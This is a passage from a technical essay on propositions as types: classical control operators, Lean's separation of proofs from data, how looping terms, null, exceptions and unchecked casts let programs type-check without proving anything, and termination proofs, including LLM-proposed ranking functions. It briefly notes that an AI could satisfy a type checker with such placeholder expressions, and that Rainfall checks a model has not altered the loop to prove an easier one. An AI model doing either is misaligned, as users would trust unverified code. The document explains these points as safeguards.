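Another program that does a case analysis on this value first receives the tag right and a supposed refutation of A, so it continues as if A were false. If it ever applies the refutation to a proof a of A, execution jumps back to the case analysis, which this time receives left a. Excluded middle therefore gives a provisional answer without ever deciding whether A holds.

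Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, is the type of call/cc. Call/cc passes the saved continuation, which has type A → B, to its argument. B can be any type because calling the continuation never returns. Griffin could also use C to define the other connectives from implication and ⊥, which is impossible in intuitionistic logic. For instance, A ∧ B becomes ¬(A → ¬B), and the pair ⟨M, N⟩ becomes λf.f M N.

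Griffin also proved that every typed program in this language finishes. The proof translates each program into the simply typed lambda calculus by making its continuation an explicit input, so that an infinite run of the original would give an infinite run of the translation. Programmers already knew this translation as the continuation-passing style transformation. In logic, it turns a classical proof of A into an intuitionistic proof of the double negation of a translated version of A. Chetan Murthy later connected it with the double-negation translations that Kolmogorov and Gödel devised to relate the two logics.

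Types guarantee less in this language, though. A function of type A → B may jump instead of returning a B, and its type doesn't show which it will do. The order of evaluation also matters. If M and N both jump, the result of M N depends on which runs first, whereas in the simply typed lambda calculus every order gives the same result. Griffin's paper left open why classical logic should correspond to jumps at all. Several researchers, including Wadler, have since designed other languages that match classical logic.

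Given Griffin's result, the claim that the correspondence holds only for constructive logic is too strong. A user on the Lean community's chat forum attributed that claim to a 2019 post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, titled "Proofs are not programs". The title is, however, close to the truth as a description of how Lean treats classical proofs.

### How Lean separates propositions from data

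Lean puts propositions in `Prop` and types of data, such as numbers and lists, in `Type`. Implications and ordinary functions use the same arrow, but most other connectives have one version for `Prop` and another for `Type`.

| Proposition | Data | What a program can do only with the data version |
|---|---|---|
| `p ∧ q` | `A × B` | store two pieces of data |
| `p ∨ q` | `Sum A B` | check the tag |
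| `∃ x, p x` | `{ x // p x }` | read the witness |
| `p ∨ ¬p` | `Decidable p` | choose a branch of an `if` |

The difference comes from proof irrelevance. Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it accepts one wherever it would accept the other. As proofs of p → (p → p), the programs λx.λy.x and λx.λy.y therefore count as the same, and in general proofs can't carry information into a program. Lean rejects the following definition:

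```lean
def witness (h : ∃ n : Nat, n > 5) : Nat :=
  let ⟨n, _⟩ := h
  n
```

One proof of the proposition might use 6 as its witness, and another might use 7. As Rob Lewis explained on the Lean community's forum in 2020, those two proofs are equal, so the function would return different values for equal inputs. We could then prove 6 = 7. Lean therefore allows a program to take apart a proof of "there exists" only while building another proof. The restriction doesn't apply to a few propositions whose proofs contain no data to extract, such as `False`, which is why Lean allowed the unreachable branch above.

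In Lean, a proof that for every list there exists a sorted list with the same numbers is not a sorting program, even if the proof is entirely constructive. After proving this theorem, an AI system asked for verified sorting code still has to write a function and prove that its output is sorted. It can do both in one definition by using the data version of "there exists".

### Classical axioms and erasure

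Since proofs can't affect the data that a program computes, Lean's compiler erases them and generates code only for the rest. Proofs can then use classical logic freely. Three axioms are standard:

- Propositional extensionality makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- The quotient axiom makes related elements equal when we group the elements of a type into classes.
- The axiom of choice takes a proof that a type is not empty and returns an element of it.

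Excluded middle isn't on the list because it follows from them. The proof, known as Diaconescu's theorem, runs as follows for any proposition p:

1. Let U be the collection of propositions x such that x = True or p holds. Let V be the collection of those such that x = False or p holds. Neither is empty, because U contains True and V contains False.
2. Use choice to pick an element u of U and an element v of V.
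3. Either p holds, or u is True and v is False, in which case u ≠ v.
4. If p holds, then every proposition belongs to both collections. So U and V are equal, choice picks the same element from each, and u = v.
5. By step 3, either p holds or u ≠ v. If u ≠ v, then step 4 shows that p does not hold. So p ∨ ¬p.

Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, shows how such reasoning can appear inside a working program. The function `nextOdd` takes a number k and returns an odd number that is either k or k + 1, along with a proof of this. The computation is a single `if`. The proof uses the tactic `by_cases`, which relies on excluded middle and, through it, on all three axioms. The function still compiles, and it returns 5 for both 4 and 5.

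The `if` in `nextOdd` needs a value of type `Decidable (k % 2 = 1)`, which contains a procedure for finding out whether k is odd. Excluded middle would not be enough, because it gives only a proof of p ∨ ¬p, and the program couldn't check that proof's tag.

When a definition uses choice to produce data, the author has to mark it `noncomputable`. For example, Lean's textbook defines an inverse for any function f that never gives two inputs the same output. Given b, the inverse returns an a with f a = b if one exists, and a default value otherwise. The kernel accepts this as a function, and mathematicians can prove theorems about it. But Lean can't generate code for it, because the definition contains no method for finding a or even for telling whether one exists.

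Axioms also interfere with normalisation, because an axiom is a constant with no rule for simplifying it. Lean's textbook uses an axiom to prove that the functions x and 0 + x are equal, then uses this equality in a roundabout definition of the number 0. The kernel can't reduce the definition to 0 because it gets stuck at the axiom. The compiler erases the proof, so the compiled program still returns 0.

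Lean therefore type-checks most proofs but never executes them, although its kernel does some computing while checking them, as in the example of 4 + 5. Lean's reference manual states that proofs of "for all" should not be thought of as computations, even though they have the form of functions.

Users who want proofs that compute can avoid the axioms, but Lean's designers do little to separate proofs that use them from proofs that don't. *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying that much of Lean's proof automation uses axioms such as propositional extensionality. Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on, and a later section explains how to read that list.

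### Whether proof assistants use propositions as types

Paulson argues that the main proof assistants don't really use propositions as types, and that the idea proved unworkable the first time anyone tried it. In the earliest version of Automath, the symbols for propositions and types meant the same thing internally. De Bruijn separated them partly because of proof irrelevance, as the first section explained, and partly because of double negation.

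If propositions and types are the same, the axiom ¬¬A → A also applies to types of data. For a type of data, ¬¬A means only that the type is not empty. The axiom would produce a particular element from that fact alone, which makes it a form of the axiom of choice. Anyone who wants classical logic without choice therefore needs to keep propositions separate from data. Lean's users accept choice, but they still benefit from the separation because it lets them use excluded middle in proofs and still run their programs.

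Paulson's main objection is to proof irrelevance, and it is clearest for "or". Under Heyting's account, the value of a proof of A ∨ B lies in its tag. Proof irrelevance makes all such proofs equal, so the type has at most one element and the tag is lost. Paulson compares the situation to functional programming languages, which in his view do not actually use the lambda calculus either. His point is that a beautiful theory need not have practical value.

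He also describes a difficulty with dependent types. Lists of length n and lists of length 0 + n are the same thing to a mathematician, but they are different types in Lean, because showing that 0 + n equals n takes a proof by induction. If a checker had to treat types as the same whenever their values were provably equal, type checking would become undecidable. If it doesn't, a term of type p(x) is not automatically a term of type p(y), even when x = y. Lean's users get around this with an explicit step that cites the proof of x = y, which is safe but can be tedious. (In *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025), Paulson also calls stored proof terms a waste of space, a complaint that a later section takes up.)

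The best reply is in Lean's textbook, although the textbook doesn't present it as a reply. `Prop` is the lowest level of Lean's hierarchy of types, so every proposition is a type, and checking a proof is still type checking. The textbook suggests that constructivists can regard a proposition as a specification of the data that counts as a proof, while everyone else can treat the arrangement as a "coding trick" in which each proposition is a type that is empty if the proposition is false and has exactly one element if it is true. Proof irrelevance rules out the constructivist reading for `Prop` but fits the coding trick.

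So the dispute is largely about what "propositions as types" means. In a 2020 discussion on the Coq community's forum, Karl Palmskog quoted the computer scientist Robert Harper, who takes the principle to mean that "there is no distinction between programs and proofs". By that standard Paulson is right about Lean, which separates proofs from programs at every stage from type checking to compilation. His case is weaker for Rocq and Agda, where proof irrelevance is optional. Rocq, for example, offers it in a separate universe of propositions, `SProp`.

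Lean keeps the first two of Wadler's three levels, propositions as types and proofs as terms, but makes little use of the third, simplification of proofs as evaluation of programs. Checking a proof about AI-written code requires only the first two.

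## Why a program that may loop proves nothing

The proofs in the previous sections come from languages in which every program finishes. Most programming languages also allow programs that run forever, and in those languages a program can have a type without proving the corresponding proposition. For example, if a language has a fixed-point operator of type (A → A) → A for every type A, applying it to the identity function gives a program that has type A but runs forever, even when the proposition A is false.

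### Proving everything with the identity function

A language has general recursion if a function may call itself with no guarantee that the calls end. We can add this to lambda calculus with a single operator, fix, which has type (A → A) → A for every type A. It has one rule:

fix f ⟶ f (fix f)

For example, the factorial function is fix (λg.λn. if n = 0 then 1 else n × g (n − 1)). Here A is the type of functions from numbers to numbers, and g stands for the factorial function inside its own definition. Given the input 3, the program unfolds fix four times and returns 6.

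Nothing stops us from applying fix to the identity function instead.

| Step | Term and type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | λx.x : A → A | the identity function |
| 2 | fix : (A → A) → A | the type of fix |
| 3 | fix (λx.x) : A | elimination, from steps 1 and 2 |

Since A can be any type, fix (λx.x) is a "proof" of every proposition, including ⊥. Running it gives

fix (λx.x) ⟶ (λx.x) (fix (λx.x)) ⟶ fix (λx.x) ⟶ …

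and so on forever, so it never returns a value of type A.

Deleting the terms from the table leaves a derivation in logic, where the type of fix is the axiom (A → A) → A. Since A → A is a theorem, modus ponens gives A, for any A. The axiom permits circular reasoning, because it lets us conclude A once we have derived A from itself. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) gives the same argument and concludes that the typing rule for fix is incompatible with logic. The earlier proof that "false" has no proof doesn't apply here, because it relied on every program finishing.

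Restricting fix to types that already have a value, such as the natural numbers, would not make the logic consistent. Let n be fix (λk.k + 1), which has type Nat. By the rule for fix, n unfolds to n + 1. If the logic treats a program as equal to what it unfolds to, then n = n + 1. But we can prove by induction that no number equals its own successor, so we again have a proof of ⊥.

Real languages rarely need a special operator for this, because a definition can simply mention itself. *PML 2* (2019) gives this example in Haskell, where `forall a. a` is a type that would have to yield a value of every other type:

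```haskell
type Empty = forall a. a

bad :: Empty
bad = bad
```

Mario Carneiro gave the same proof of "false" in one line on the Lean community's chat forum in 2020, `def foo : false := foo`. Lean rejects this definition, for reasons the next section explains.

A valid proof can use recursion. A proof by induction that every natural number has some property is a recursive function, which proves the property for n + 1 by calling itself on n. The calls end because the number keeps getting smaller. If the function calls itself on n + 1 instead, it has the same type, but the calls never end and the argument is circular. *Termination Casts* (2010) describes non-terminating recursion as an unsound inductive proof.

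Language designers accept the inconsistency because general recursion is so useful. Wadler explains that in typed lambda calculus without general recursion, every program halts, but some computable functions can't be defined. Adding general recursion makes every computable function definable, but then no algorithm can decide which programs halt. *In Search of Effectful Dependent Types* (2017) adds that general recursion is often more convenient even for functions that a total language can express, since the programmer doesn't have to prove that they terminate.

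### Curry's paradox as a program

A language can have loops even if no function calls itself. Simply typed lambda calculus rules out the self-application x x, but many programming languages let us define a type D that equals D → A, which makes x x legal. The table below derives A from the definition D = D → A. To read this as logic, let A be "1 = 0". Then D is the sentence "if this sentence is true, then 1 = 0".

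| Step | Term and type | Logical reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x : D | assume that the sentence is true |
| 2 | x : D → A | by definition, if the sentence is true, then 1 = 0 |
| 3 | x x : A | so, under the assumption, 1 = 0 |
| 4 | λx.x x : D → A | discharging the assumption, if the sentence is true, then 1 = 0 |
| 5 | λx.x x : D | by definition, that is the sentence itself, so it is true |
| 6 | (λx.x x) (λx.x x) : A | so 1 = 0 |

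Logicians call this Curry's paradox, after the same Haskell Curry, who published it in 1942. The program in the last step is the one that turns into itself forever. In Haskell, it looks like this:

```haskell
newtype D a = MkD (D a -> a)

selfApply :: D a -> a
selfApply (MkD f) = f (MkD f)

anything :: a
anything = selfApply (MkD selfApply)
```

The constructor `MkD` converts a function of type `D → A` into a value of type `D`. Only the type `D` is recursive. Neither `selfApply` nor `anything` refers to itself, so a programmer who searched the code for recursive functions would find none.

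Recursive types such as lists are harmless, because a list contains a smaller list. D causes trouble because it appears to the left of an arrow in its own definition. Rocq rejects such definitions, and *One Monad to Prove Them All* (2018) shows the error message for a type whose constructor takes a function from that same type to numbers. According to the same paper, Agda once did not check for termination and therefore did not check for this either.

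A looping term does not make a logic inconsistent if its type is a true proposition and no false equation follows from it. *Monotone recursive types and recursive data representations in Cedille* (2020) describes a consistent theory in which (λx.x x) (λx.x x) has the type Top, which corresponds to a trivially true proposition. Other looping terms become typable in this theory under a false assumption, which would prove everything even without them. Normalisation is therefore sufficient for consistency but not necessary. The loop in Curry's program, however, can be given any type, including one that corresponds to a false proposition.

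### Girard's paradox and the type of all types

The third source of loops is a type of all types. The number 7 has type Nat, and the simplest way to give Nat itself a type is to add a type called Type, which contains every type, including itself. The first version of Martin-Löf's type theory had an axiom that such a type exists. In *An Intuitionistic Theory of Types*, Martin-Löf recalls giving up the axiom after the logician Jean-Yves Girard showed him that it led to a contradiction.

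Girard's argument resembles an older paradox about ordinals, the numbers that mathematicians use to measure the length of orderings, including infinite ones. Call an ordering well-founded if it has no infinite descending chain, meaning that we can't keep moving to smaller elements forever. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Using the type of all types, form a type U that contains a code for every well-founded ordering on every type.
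2. Order the codes in U. One code is below another if the first ordering fits inside the second, entirely below some element of it.
3. Prove that this ordering of U is itself well-founded. It therefore has its own code in U, which we can call Ω.
4. For each code a in U, the codes below a form a smaller ordering, which fits inside U entirely below a. So the code of this smaller ordering is below Ω.
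5. Replacing each a with the code from step 4 preserves the order. So the whole of U fits inside itself, entirely below Ω, which means that Ω is below Ω.
6. But then Ω, Ω, Ω, … is an infinite descending chain, which contradicts step 3.

A Rocq library formalizes this argument, taking the existence of a type like U as a hypothesis. Alonso (2026), in *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant*, explains what happens if we try to supply such a type. Rocq accepts the obvious definition, a record containing a type and a relation on it, but reports a "Universe Inconsistency" when we use it in the paradox. Rocq arranges its types of types in levels, each belonging to the one above, and a type that collects all orderings at one level belongs to a higher level. It therefore can't contain a code for its own ordering. Alonso points out that Rocq has no special test for the paradox, since its ordinary checks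 on levels are enough to exclude it.

The contradiction is also a program of type ⊥, so it can't have a normal form. In 1986, Albert Meyer and Mark Reinhold suggested using Girard's paradox to build a version of fix. Coquand recounts in *A variation of Reynolds-Hurkens Paradox* (2023) that he implemented a form of the paradox and found that the term, unlike Curry's program, did not reduce to itself. Meyer then found that the paradox did yield a family of looping combinators, which unfold to f (f (f …)) just as fix f does, except that the term doing the unfolding changes at each step. This makes type checking undecidable, because a checker for dependent types has to run programs to find out whether two types are the same.

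Haskell's main compiler, GHC, accepts a type of all types. In *Dependent Types in Haskell* (2016), which proposes adding dependent types to the language, Eisenberg acknowledges that such a type makes looping terms possible but is "unbothered by this" because Haskell has many other looping terms.

### Exceptions, null values and casts

Programs can also have any type without looping. In Haskell, `error` takes a message and has whatever return type the surrounding code needs. Under the correspondence, its type means "a string implies A", and since strings exist, A follows. In Rust, `panic!()` stops the program and can be used wherever the compiler expects a value. Python and TypeScript also accept a function that is declared to return a number but only raises an exception.

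Jumps alone do not make a logic inconsistent, since Griffin's control operators also jump and correspond to a consistent classical logic. A program that jumps to one of Griffin's saved continuations must pass it a value of the type it accepts, but a program can throw an exception with only an error message, which is no evidence for A.

Java's `null` is a value of every class and interface type, including types that the programmer meant to leave empty. Amin and Tate (2016), in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, show how much damage this can do. They define a class `Constrain<A, B>` whose second type must be a subtype of its first, meaning that every B also counts as an A. An object of this class works like a proof that B is a subtype of A. Their program then goes through these steps:

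1. It declares a variable of type `Constrain<U, ? super T>`. The question mark stands for an unknown type that is a supertype of T and, because of the rule for the class, a subtype of U.
2. If such an object existed, every T would therefore also be a U. For unrelated types, nobody can construct one.
3. The program sets the variable to `null`, which the compiler accepts.
4. A method uses the supposed subtype relation to return a value of type T as a value of type U.

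The resulting function, `coerce`, turns any type into any other without a cast, so its type corresponds to the proposition "anything implies anything". Amin and Tate use it to turn the number 0 into a string. Version 1.8 of javac, the standard Java compiler, accepted this program. Two other compilers rejected it, but only because they solved the type constraints in a different order, and both accepted a variant with a similar flaw. When run, the program failed because an integer cannot be cast to a string. The Java virtual machine caught the mistake because it makes its own checks and does not rely on these parts of the type system. Java and Scala had both contained the flaw since 2004. Someone had found it in Scala in 2008, but its wider significance went unnoticed until Amin and Tate's work.

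With an unchecked cast, the programmer tells the type checker to accept a value at a different type. In Python, `cast(int, "seven")` passes the type checker as an integer, but at run time it is still the string "seven". TypeScript's `as` works in much the same way. In these cases the program does return a value, but not one of the stated type.

For each of five languages, the table gives one expression that the type checker accepts at any type T, with the restriction noted for Java.

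| Language | Expression | What happens when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell | `let x = x in x` | it never returns |
| Rust | `panic!()` | it stops with an error |
| Java | `null` | it returns null (T must be a class or interface type) |
| TypeScript | `null as unknown as T` | it returns null |
| Python with type hints | `cast(T, None)` | it returns `None` |

So in all five languages, a program can type-check even if its type is not a theorem. AI systems write much of their code in these languages, and a system that can't write the requested function can still satisfy the type checker with an expression from the table. A more informative type would not prevent this, because these expressions fit informative types just as well.

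### What a type guarantees if the program returns

In a language with general recursion, M : A means only that if M returns, it returns an A. Likewise, a function of type A → B, given an A, returns a B if it returns at all. *Kind polymorphism*, a page of the manual for the Haskell compiler GHC, warns that a "proof" written in Haskell is not an irrefutable mathematical proof. GHC guarantees only that if a program compiles and runs to completion, its result has the stated type.

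Under this reading, even the typing fix (λx.x) : ⊥ is correct. It means that if the program returns, it returns a value of the empty type. No such value exists, so the program never returns. Rust uses its empty type `!` the same way, to mark functions that never return to their caller.

Exceptions don't break the conditional reading either, because a program that throws an exception doesn't return a value. Unchecked casts do break it. Carneiro observed in the same discussion that a language that corresponds to an inconsistent logic may still have a type system that nobody can break, and that an unchecked cast is a separate way to break one. The conditional reading is therefore reasonable for Haskell and Rust code that avoids their unsafe features. In Python and TypeScript, it holds only if nobody has misused casts or the type `Any` (`any` in TypeScript), which turns off checking.

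For ordinary data, the conditional reading is often all a programmer needs. If a program of type Integer finishes, we have an integer. The conditional reading is much less useful for proofs of "for all" statements, because those proofs are functions. For example, λn.fix (λx.x) has the type ∀n, P(n) for any property P. It begins with λ, so running it immediately returns a function. The loop starts only when we apply that function to a number. Even if another program of this type finishes when applied to 1, 2 and 3, we learn nothing about 4. Running a supposed proof that a sorting function is always correct would therefore be a form of testing.

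If proofs can loop, a program also has to run them before relying on them. In Eisenberg's design for Haskell, a program can use a proof that two types are equal to convert a value from one type to the other. A loop can "prove" any such equality, but if the program runs the looping proof first, it never reaches the unsafe conversion. Lean's compiler can erase proofs because they can't loop, but in a language with general recursion, erasing a looping proof would let the program perform the unsafe conversion. *Irrelevance, Heterogeneous Equality, and Call-by-value Dependent Type Systems* (2012) studies a language that permits erasure only for expressions that are already values. This restriction keeps the language safe, but it makes a function for joining lists asymptotically slower because the function has to compute a proof as it runs.

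Another solution is to state in the type that a program might not finish. *Step-Indexed Normalization for a Language with General Recursion* (2012) describes a proposal by Robert Constable and Scott Smith for a separate type, written Ā, for computations that would yield an A if they finished. The operator fix then has type (Ā → Ā) → Ā. Applying it to the identity function gives a term of type Ā, which is not a proof of A. To keep the logic consistent, Constable and Smith still had to restrict the types at which fix is available.

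### Reasoning as if every program finished

In Haskell, reversing a list twice doesn't always give back the original. Suppose the list `xs` begins with 0 but computing the rest of it never finishes. A program can still read the 0 from `xs`, but `reverse (reverse xs)` loops forever without yielding anything, because `reverse` has to find the end of the list first. Programmers often ignore infinite loops when they reason about code, so they might replace `reverse (reverse xs)` with `xs` even though the two can behave differently.

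Careless use of equations between programs can prove absurdities. The language ML computes both parts of a pair before building it. If loop is an expression that never finishes, then (x, loop) and (y, loop) both run forever, so they are equal. Applying the law that the first part of (x, z) is x to both pairs then gives x = y, for any x and y.

Danielsson, Hughes and colleagues (2006), in *Fast and Loose Reasoning is Morally Correct*, proved that this style of reasoning is nevertheless safe under certain conditions. They gave one programming language two interpretations. In the total interpretation, types are ordinary sets and every function returns a value. The partial interpretation resembles Haskell and includes undefined and infinite values. They then defined a relation called moral equality on the values of the partial interpretation:

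- Two pieces of data that contain no functions are morally equal if they are equal and total, which means that no part of them is undefined.
- Two functions are morally equal if both are defined and they map morally equal inputs to morally equal outputs.

The main theorem implies that if two programs are equal in the total interpretation, they are morally equal in the partial one. So a chain of equations that ignores loops can't turn a terminating program into a looping one.

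"Fast and Loose Reasoning is Morally Correct" gives the example of a program that reverses a list of numbers and then adds y to each. The goal is to prove that subtracting y from each number and reversing again restores the list. In a total language, the proof takes a few lines. A direct proof in the partial language must also establish at each step that the list and its numbers are finite and fully defined. The paper's theorem makes the short proof enough to show that, in the partial language, the second program undoes the first for all total, finite lists and numbers. The paper suggests that proof checkers could use the theorem to ignore undefined values much of the time. The theorem could also justify modelling a Haskell function in a total language, proving an equation about the model and then running the Haskell version.

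The theorem concerns only equations, so a proof that two programs differ in the total interpretation doesn't show that they are morally different. The language it covers is also much simpler than Haskell. For example, it lacks polymorphism, which lets one function work at many types, and it treats some data types slightly differently. Total reasoning isn't always easier, either. For two functions, one that computes running sums and one that recovers the original numbers, the paper's direct proof about the partial language was more concise and also covered infinite lists.

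The theorem's most important limit is that it does not cover fix. The language it covers allows only restricted forms of recursion, which guarantee that every complete program denotes a total value. fix is not total, because it turns the identity function, which is total, into a program that loops. The theorem therefore can't be used to show that a program finishes. A programmer can still apply this kind of reasoning to a function written with fix by first proving separately that the function is total, but Danielsson and colleagues warn that such a proof may take a lot of work.

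## Showing that a program terminates, and what to do when it should not

Proving termination separately takes little work for most functions. When a programmer defines a recursive function, Lean tries to prove that it terminates, and often succeeds without help. If Lean fails, the programmer can supply a proof or choose a kind of definition that doesn't need one, though the second option limits what can be proved about the function in Lean.

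### Recursion on a smaller piece of the input

The easiest functions to check are those that call themselves only on a piece of their own input. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* has an example much like this one:

```lean
def countdown (k : Nat) : List Nat :=
  match k with
  | 0 => []
  | m + 1 => m :: countdown m
```

For example, `countdown 3` is the list [2, 1, 0]. Every natural number in Lean is either 0 or m + 1 for a smaller number m, and `match` separates the two cases. Each call removes one "+ 1", so the calls must reach 0. The same method, structural recursion, works for lists and trees, because a list contains a shorter list and a tree contains smaller trees.

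Lean's test for structural recursion depends only on the form of the definition. If we replace the `match` with the test `k == 0` and make the recursive call on `k - 1`, the function computes the same lists, but Lean reports that it could not prove termination. The function now gets `k - 1` by subtraction instead of taking a piece of `k` with `match`, so the proof needs facts about subtraction. If we write the test as `k = 0`, Lean can find those facts automatically by the method in the next subsection.

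Lean's logic has no recursive functions (Breitner, 2025, *Recursive Definitions in Lean*), so Lean has to translate recursive definitions into non-recursive ones. The translated function receives a table of its own results for all smaller inputs, and a lookup in the table replaces each recursive call. For example, if a function is defined by `half (n + 2) = half n + 1`, the table for the input `n + 2` holds the results for `n + 1`, `n` and everything below, so the call `half n` becomes a lookup of the result for `n`. If the table has no entry for a call, the translation fails.

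Lean builds the table with a built-in function, the recursor, whose type is the principle of induction. The kernel checks only the translated definition, so a bug in Lean's search for termination proofs can't let a looping function into the logic.

### A measure that falls at each call

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and repeats this until the second number is 0. *Termination and Well-Founded Recursion*, a Lean tutorial, lists it among the functions that structural recursion doesn't cover, because the remainder is a computed value. For 48 and 18, it makes these calls:

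| Call | Division |
|---|---|
| gcd(48, 18) | 48 = 2 × 18 + 12 |
| gcd(18, 12) | 18 = 1 × 12 + 6 |
| gcd(12, 6) | 12 = 2 × 6 + 0 |
| gcd(6, 0) | none, so the result is 6 |

The second argument goes 18, 12, 6, 0. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so the second argument falls at every call, whatever the starting numbers. Since a natural number can't fall forever, the calls end. A quantity that proves termination in this way is a measure, or ranking function. In Lean, the programmer can state the measure after `termination_by` and prove that it falls after `decreasing_by`:

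```lean
def gcd (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : b = 0 then a else gcd b (a % b)
termination_by b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt a (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero h)
```

Here `a % b` is the remainder, and the last line proves that it is less than b, using the fact h that b is not 0.

Having to prove termination can expose a bug. The Lean Language Reference defines division as repeated subtraction, where dividing n by k calls the function again on n − k. The measure that must decrease is n, so the programmer has to show that n − k < n. This is false if k is 0, and the program would then run forever, so the definition checks for 0 first.

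The measure can be computed from several arguments. Binary search looks for a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range between two positions i and j. Each recursive call either raises i or lowers j, so j − i decreases and can serve as the measure. Lean tries differences like this automatically.

Some functions need a pair of numbers as their measure. A standard example is Ackermann's function:

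```lean
def ack : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0, b => b + 1
  | a + 1, 0 => ack a 1
  | a + 1, b + 1 => ack a (ack (a + 1) b)
termination_by a b => (a, b)
```

Lean orders pairs the way a dictionary orders words, comparing the first numbers and using the second ones only to break ties. In the last line of the definition, the inner call keeps a + 1 and lowers b + 1 to b. The outer call lowers a + 1 to a, so its pair is also smaller, even though its second argument may be enormous. A sequence of shrinking pairs must end, because the first number can fall only finitely many times, and between those falls the second number can also fall only finitely many times.

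Lean translates recursion on a decreasing measure into structural recursion on a proof, which the kernel can check. Lean defines a value as accessible if every smaller value is accessible, so a proof that 18 is accessible contains a proof that 12 is. The translated function recurses on these smaller proofs. Accessibility is one of the few propositions whose proofs Lean lets a program take apart.

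The translation makes such functions awkward to use in other proofs. For example, the kernel can't check that dividing n by 0 gives 0 just by computing, although the equation has a short proof. Compiled programs avoid this problem because Lean's compiler uses the original recursive definition.

### Measures found by AI

Every terminating program without random choices has a measure, but finding it can be hard. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, had language models propose measures for loops in C programs and used a conventional verifier to check them. One of their examples is this loop:

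```c
while (x > 0) {
  x = x - y;
  y = y + 1;
}
```

If y starts at −100, x grows for the first hundred iterations and begins to fall only when y becomes positive. No measure of the form ax + by + c works for this loop, but a measure with two phases does. In the first phase, −y falls until it is negative, and in the second, x falls until the loop ends.

Their system, Rainfall, works as follows:

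1. It marks places in the program where the model may add code. The model uses them to record its measure and to assert that the measure falls and that the loop ends when the measure runs out.
2. It checks that the model has not changed the original program. Otherwise the model could replace x − y with x − 1 and prove that an easier loop terminates.
3. It checks that the assertions cover every condition that a measure must meet.
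4. A verifier, UAutomizer, tries to prove that the assertions hold for every input.
5. If any check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

Suppose the model proposes −y followed by x − 2. If x and y are both 1, both parts of the measure are negative, but the loop still has an iteration to run. The verifier reports this input, and the model can correct x − 2 to x.

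The test set contained 358 terminating programs, each with a single loop.

| System | Programs proved to terminate |
|---|---|
| UAutomizer alone | 283 |
| PROTON 2.1, winner of a 2026 competition for termination provers | 311 |
| Rainfall with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 333 |
| Rainfall and PROTON combined | 346 |

UAutomizer proved 50 more programs when a model supplied the measures than when it had to find them itself. Rainfall proved 302 programs on the model's first attempt and the other 31 with the help of error messages. But users have to trust UAutomizer, a far larger program than Lean's kernel.

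Li and colleagues examined nine failures and found that in at least three, the model's measure was correct but the verifier couldn't confirm it within 60 seconds. They tested only small programs already known to terminate, and some appear twice in the test set. Their proofs also ignore integer overflow, which needs a separate check.

### The Collatz function

Neither people nor AI systems have been able to prove that certain short functions terminate. The function below takes a number n, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. It repeats this until it reaches 1, then returns the number of steps.

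```lean
def next (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

def steps (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then 0 else steps (next n) + 1
```

Starting from 6, the numbers are 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so `steps` returns 8. Starting from 27, they climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps to reach 1. Lean rejects `steps` because it finds no measure. n can't serve as the measure because it often rises.

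The claim that `steps` returns a result for every n is the Collatz conjecture, which Lothar Collatz introduced in 1937. If the conjecture is true, the number of steps remaining is a measure, because it falls by one at each call. But to use this measure, we would first have to prove that the number is always finite, which is the conjecture itself.

The conjecture is still open. (A supposed disproof of July 2026 was false, as a later section explains.) Barina's computing project, described in *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, had confirmed it for all numbers below about 2.4 × 10²¹ by 7 November 2026, so `steps` terminates for every starting number that fits in 64 bits. In September 2026, ProofAtlas, a project in which AI agents work on open problems, released a Lean-checked proof that for every large enough X, at least a fixed fraction of the numbers n below X reach 1 within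 10.46 ln(n) steps. Lean would accept `steps` only with a proof that it terminates for every n.

### Why every checker rejects some terminating programs

A better checker could accept more functions than Lean does, but no checker can accept exactly the functions that terminate. Suppose that one did, and that it always gave an answer. We could then use it to find out whether any program P halts on an input x:

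1. Write a function that ignores its own input and runs P on x.
2. Give this function to the checker.
3. If the checker accepts it, P halts on x. If not, P runs forever.

Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program terminates. A checker that always answers and never accepts a function that runs forever must therefore reject some functions that terminate. Most of these rejections matter little in practice, because the programmer can rewrite the function or supply a measure that decreases with each recursive call.

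### Fuel

A programmer who can't prove termination can still make a function total by giving it fuel, an extra number that limits how many calls it may make:

```lean
def stepsWithin : Nat → Nat → Option Nat
  | 0, _ => none
  | fuel + 1, n =>
    if n ≤ 1 then some 0
    else (· + 1) <$> stepsWithin fuel (next n)
```

A value of type `Option Nat` is either `some` number or `none`, and `<$>` adds 1 to the number if there is one. Each call uses one unit of fuel, so the recursion is structural and Lean accepts it immediately. For n = 27, the function returns `some 111` with 112 units of fuel and `none` with 111.

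We can prove that any number this function returns is the correct count, and that extra fuel never changes the answer once there is one. But to prove that for every n some amount of fuel is enough, we would still have to prove the Collatz conjecture.

The result `none` may mean that the function would have run forever or only that the limit was too low. Callers have to choose a limit and decide what to do when the function reaches it. Limits built into a program also tend to appear as conditions in theorems about it. The next section discusses one such size limit, in a theorem about lean-zip, a compression library.

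### Definitions in Lean without a termination proof

Lean also accepts recursive functions that may call themselves forever, if the programmer marks them with a keyword. The choice of keyword determines how much anyone can prove about the function.

| Keyword | What Lean requires | What a theorem can establish |
|---|---|---|
| none | a termination proof | anything that follows from the definition |
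| `partial_fixpoint` | a restricted form of recursion | anything that follows from the defining equation |
| `partial` | a return type with at least one value | only what would hold for any function of the same type |
| `unsafe` | nothing | nothing, since theorems can't mention the function |

Marking `steps` as `partial` lets it compile and run. In the logic, it becomes a constant with a type but no definition. The return type must have at least one value because otherwise the function's existence would prove "false".

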